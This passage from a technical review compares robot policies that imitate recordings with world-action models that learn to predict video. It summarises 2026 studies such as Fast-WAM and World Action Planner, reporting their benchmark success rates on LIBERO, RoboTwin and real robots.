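The recordings could also support planning. People went left in 62 per cent of them. The vase stayed upright on a left pass in 54 per cent of all recordings and on a right pass in 6 per cent. It therefore survived 87 per cent of passes on the left (0.54/0.62) and 16 per cent of those on the right (0.06/0.38). A planner designed to protect the vase would always go left and could expect to succeed 87 per cent of the time, whereas an imitator would succeed 60 per cent of the time.

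The planner could be badly wrong, however, if the table sometimes wobbles in a way that the operators can feel but the camera does not show. Suppose that when the table wobbles, the vase falls whichever side the arm passes, and the operators mostly go right. The recordings could contain the same proportions as before, even though always going left would save the vase only 60 per cent of the time. The recordings show what happened when a person decided to go left, but planning requires predicting what would happen if the robot went left regardless of the person's reasons. Yu writes this as P(Y | H, do(A = a)), where "do" means that something outside the recorded situation sets the action.

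Recordings can also leave out an action altogether. Yu shows the consequences with a pair of environments that each allow two actions. These could be two kinds of machine that look identical and have two buttons. The first button always pays 50p, and the people in the recordings always press it. The second pays £1 on one kind of machine and nothing on the other. A robot that presses each button half the time loses an average of 25p on either kind, compared with the best choice. This is the smallest possible worst-case loss, because any other mix loses more on one kind of machine. A robot that imitates the recordings never presses the second button, so it loses 50p on every machine where that button pays £1. One trial press would show which kind of machine it was, and the robot could then choose correctly.

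This is a strong result about information, but it doesn't show that the robot needs a predictive model. A model-free learner that tried the second button once and stored its value would do just as well. The result does show that predicting video from the same recordings can't replace the missing trial.

### Prediction as a training signal

Most world-action models generate video each time they choose their next movements, starting from random noise and removing it in steps until images appear. The network in *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns to predict video during training but does not generate video when it runs. It processes the current image once and then produces movements.

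They compared it with two versions that still generate the future. One produces the images and the movements together, and the other finishes the images first. A fourth version never learned to predict video. All four started from the same video generator, and none had previous training on other robots' recordings. The tests were two sets of simulated tasks: LIBERO, which has 40 tasks such as putting pots on a stove, and RoboTwin 2.0, which has 50 tasks for two arms. The table gives success rates in per cent.

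| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Learns to predict video, generates none when it runs | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Generates images and movements together | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Generates images first, then movements | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| Never learns to predict video | 83.8 | 93.5 |

Skipping the generation of future images at run time changed the score by less than one point on LIBERO and did not lower it on RoboTwin. Without training in video prediction, scores fell by 8 points on RoboTwin and 4 on LIBERO. The effect was even larger when a real robot folded towels, where the version without video training succeeded only 10 per cent of the time. The network took 190 milliseconds to produce a set of movements when it skipped the images, compared with 810 for the version that generated them first.

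Prediction therefore helped mainly as a training signal. Learning to predict video seems to have helped the network process the present image better. The policy still learned its movements by imitating recordings, whereas Dreamer's actor practised inside a learned model.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. In one set of 100 trials of opening a microwave, the version that generated images and movements together succeeded 3 times, while the version that generated no images succeeded 62 times. In hanging up a mug, the first version succeeded 71 times and the second 58. Generating images may help with some tasks and hinder others, or the results may vary widely between training runs.

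In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026; a different Yu) asked whether the network has to generate video even in training. They replaced image generation with the simpler task of predicting, from the present image, the numbers that a second, fixed network uses to describe a future image. After training, they removed the part that made these predictions.

LIBERO-Plus repeats the LIBERO tasks with changes such as a moved camera or different lighting. On these tasks, the Fast-WAM network scored 45.6 per cent when it learned only from actions, 55.3 per cent when it also learned to generate video, and 55.6 per cent when it learned to predict the description of future images. In a control where it had to describe the present image, it scored 44.6 per cent, which suggests that the benefit came from prediction and not merely from an extra training task.

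The result was less clear-cut in a second network, where describing the present raised the score from 61.4 to 69.7 per cent and predicting the future raised it to 80.0. The quality of the descriptions also mattered less than one might expect. Even when the network producing them had random weights, predicting its descriptions of the future raised Fast-WAM's score to 58.6 per cent.

### Unfamiliar scenes and tasks

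A robot that succeeds 97 per cent of the time leaves little room for improvement, so tests on familiar tasks may miss a benefit of predicting the future at run time. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, therefore compared two versions of the Fast-WAM design on harder tests. Both learned to predict video. The only difference was whether the part that produces movements could read the part that represents future images. The success rates, in per cent, were:

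| Test | Reads the future | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.8 | 96.9 |
| Changed scenes (LIBERO-Plus) | 67.7 | 53.8 |
| 10 demonstrations per task, not 40 to 50 | 97.0 | 88.5 |
| New tasks, no data | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| New tasks, video without recorded movements | 69.9 | 5.9 |

In the last row, both versions saw videos of the new tasks, but only the one that could use the predicted future learned to perform them. This is probably because its movement part had already learned to turn predicted images into movements, so it could perform the new tasks once the video part could predict them.

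The robot did not need clear pictures of the future. In a test on one group of LIBERO tasks, Zhou and colleagues stopped the video process after the first of its ten steps, when the network had processed the present image together with pure noise in place of future images. This one-step version performed within two points of the full process. On new tasks learned from video, it beat the version that could not read the future by about 90 points.

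Zhou and colleagues then trained a network to work with a single step. It scored 79.5 per cent on LIBERO-Plus and took 75 milliseconds to produce a set of movements, compared with 287 for the full video process and 62 for the version without a future. When they replaced the noise with zeros on the same group of LIBERO tasks, success on tasks learned from video fell from 97 to 10 per cent, because the video generator had learned to process noise. They also tested the method on a real two-armed robot, using a new task that it had seen only in videos. The robot had to store objects in a given order, and it succeeded 88 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the full video process and 10 per cent for the version without a future.

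These networks predict how the task will probably continue, and then produce movements to match. The prediction never becomes an image that a person could recognise. The networks do not make a separate prediction for each possible movement and compare the results.

Predictions also seem to matter more at some moments than others. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Use Imagination*, ran 500 trials on a real robot with five long tasks, such as handing over a plate. When they prevented the part that controls movement from reading predicted images, a larger share of the failures occurred while the robot was looking for an object or approaching it. When they disturbed different parts of the prediction, they found that the more distant future mattered most before contact and the near future mattered most during grasping and placing. This is plausible, since a robot approaching an object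 can use a rough idea of where it is going, but a grasp depends on what happens in the next moment.

### Information that a robot stores but does not use

A network that generates no future when it runs might still store information about the future in its activity. In *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in Fast-WAM. Using probes, they could predict changes in the scene better from its deeper layers than from those of a network trained only on actions. They then erased this information from the activity that the movement part reads, except for anything that followed from the robot's position and the recorded movement. The erasure changed the robot's movements less than starting the network from different random noise normally does, so the movements hardly depended on the erased information.

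Wang and colleagues then added connections to carry this information to the movement part. The new connections made up less than 0.6 per cent of the network. They trained versions with and without the connections, and with and without video prediction. These are the success rates on LIBERO-Plus, in per cent:

| Connections | Trained on actions only | Also trained to predict video |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.3 | 51.5 |
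| With the additions | 56.4 | 72.0 |

Learning to predict video added 5 points with the original connections and nearly 16 with the new ones. In the improved network, erasing the information about the future changed the movements considerably. On a real arm that picked artificial apples under coloured light, the improved network succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and Fast-WAM in 3. But the new connections helped even without video training, so part of the improvement did not come from prediction.

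Training on video improved Fast-WAM, even though the model made little use of the information it had stored about the future. A training signal can therefore be useful without producing a prediction that guides action.

Jo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Future Representation Distillation for Imagination-free World Action Models*, found another way to make such information usable. A fixed video network processed both the present and the future images in a recording. The researchers used *distillation*, in which one network learns from another, to train a second network to reproduce the first network's internal activity from the present image alone. They then trained a movement part to take input from the second network, which never generates video when the robot runs.

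Distillation raised the robot's success rate from 47.2 to 71.7 per cent in RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, and from 94.6 to 98.6 per cent on LIBERO. On ten kinds of task with a real arm, the robot succeeded in 32 of 50 trials, compared with 28 for DreamZero, a world-action model that generates video. A lead of four trials is too small to settle which is better. Where their results differed, DreamZero often predicted the wrong images and then repeated an action that had already failed.

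Jo and colleagues also showed their network videos of new kitchen tasks that combined several familiar skills. The videos raised average success from 0 to 21.7 per cent with distillation, but left it at 0 without. A network can apparently store a useful prediction in the way it responds to the present image, so Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that a policy has to model the future at run time to generalise well now seems too strong. However, the videos could not teach a missing skill. A robot that could not open cabinets also failed to learn to put an object inside one.

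A robot policy can also encode an instruction without acting on it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) left a simulated scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it, such as barbecue sauce instead of tomato sauce. They tested two vision-language-action policies and two world-action models, one of them Fast-WAM. All four still went for the object in the original instruction in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials. Yet in the two vision-language-action policies, probes could identify the newly requested object almost perfectly.

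The policies did use language to some extent, since replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced success on one group of LIBERO tasks from at least 97 per cent to 12 per cent or less. A plausible explanation for the failure is that many training scenes appeared with only one task, so the scene was enough to show what to do, though Jiang and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause. Learning to predict video does not guarantee that a policy will avoid this failure, since the two world-action models went for the original object in more than 96 per cent of trials.

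### A robot that compares predicted results

Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, built a robot that uses prediction to choose its actions. A vision-language model first proposes where the gripper should go, based on the scene. A controller turns this into arm movements, and a video model predicts their effects. The video model's input includes pictures of the arm in each future position, so the model mainly has to predict how the objects will respond.

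The vision-language model then examines the predicted video. If the video shows the gripper hitting the rim of a basket, for example, the model suggests a higher position. Next, the planner predicts the result of each position in a nearby grid and picks the one that looks most successful. The robot carries out that movement and repeats the process. Like the map robot, it has a predictive model in the strong sense and uses it to choose what to do.

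Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to plan when there are many tasks. They assume a world with a finite number of states and a planner that can recognise success in any task. The planner's shortfall from the best possible performance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of training episodes, however many tasks there are. For any imitator, there are worlds in which the average shortfall grows with the number of tasks, up to a maximum. If 1,000 recordings cover 100 tasks, an imitator may have only ten for each. But for a planner, one observation of what happens when the robot pushes a block is useful in every task that involves pushing it. The planner's advantage appears only when there are enough tasks, and it disappears if the planner has to learn separately what counts as success in each.

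World Action Planner outperformed leading end-to-end policies on long combinations of tasks, on tasks with moved objects and on new tasks without demonstrations. Those policies, which learned by imitation, tended to reach for where objects had been during training. But the planner also used a general vision-language model to suggest movements and evaluate the results, so prediction may not explain all of its advantage.

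*Learning What Actions Change* (2026) reports a cleaner test of prediction. Five saved versions of a policy each proposed a movement. A world model predicted a video for each proposal, a separate network estimated the chance of success, and the robot carried out the movement with the highest estimate. The researchers then replaced the world model with one that represented the effects of actions more faithfully, but kept the proposals and the success estimator the same. Average success on ALOHA-2, a two-armed robot, rose by 8.4 percentage points. This is similar to altering the map in the ring of rooms, since the robot made better choices when only the predictions changed.

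Comparing more candidates does not always help. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that a search can favour actions whose results the model overestimates. If a model wrongly predicts that a cup will stay on the edge of a shelf, a planner may put it there because of that mistake. An imitator would be less likely to try this if nobody in its recordings had done so. The planner also has to finish before the scene changes, or it will act on an old image.

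### Differences in data and pretraining

Comparisons between complete robots are much harder to interpret than controlled comparisons. The vision-language-action policy π0.5, which had extensive earlier training on robot data, was the best and fastest policy at folding towels in tests by Yuan and colleagues. Without that training, it did much worse than the Fast-WAM versions that had learned to predict video. Zhou and colleagues list π0.5 at 84.4 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, ahead of their own best network, even though π0.5 doesn't predict video. But it succeeded only 16 per cent of the time on the real tasks used by Jo and colleagues. Training on robot data can apparently make up for a lack of video prediction in some tests, but these results do not show how much of each a robot needs.

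A video generator isn't always the best starting point either. Yu and colleagues gave several kinds of network the same training in predicting the future. One that started from a vision-language model scored 81.1 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, and one that started from an image generator scored 80.0. The networks also differed in size and in how they produced movements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

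Even the controlled results vary between laboratories. Three teams trained the Fast-WAM network without prediction of the future and tested it on LIBERO. Yuan and colleagues report 93.5 per cent, Yu and colleagues 95.3, and Wang and colleagues 81.9. The apparent benefit of learning to generate video therefore ranges from about 2 points to 16. Zhou and colleagues found that using the predicted future at run time added 14 points on LIBERO-Plus, but Wang and colleagues list a difference of less than 8 for the same two designs. Small differences between designs are therefore weak evidence. The 64-point gap on tasks learned from video is much harder to explain as a quirk of training, particularly as a similar gap appeared on a real robot.
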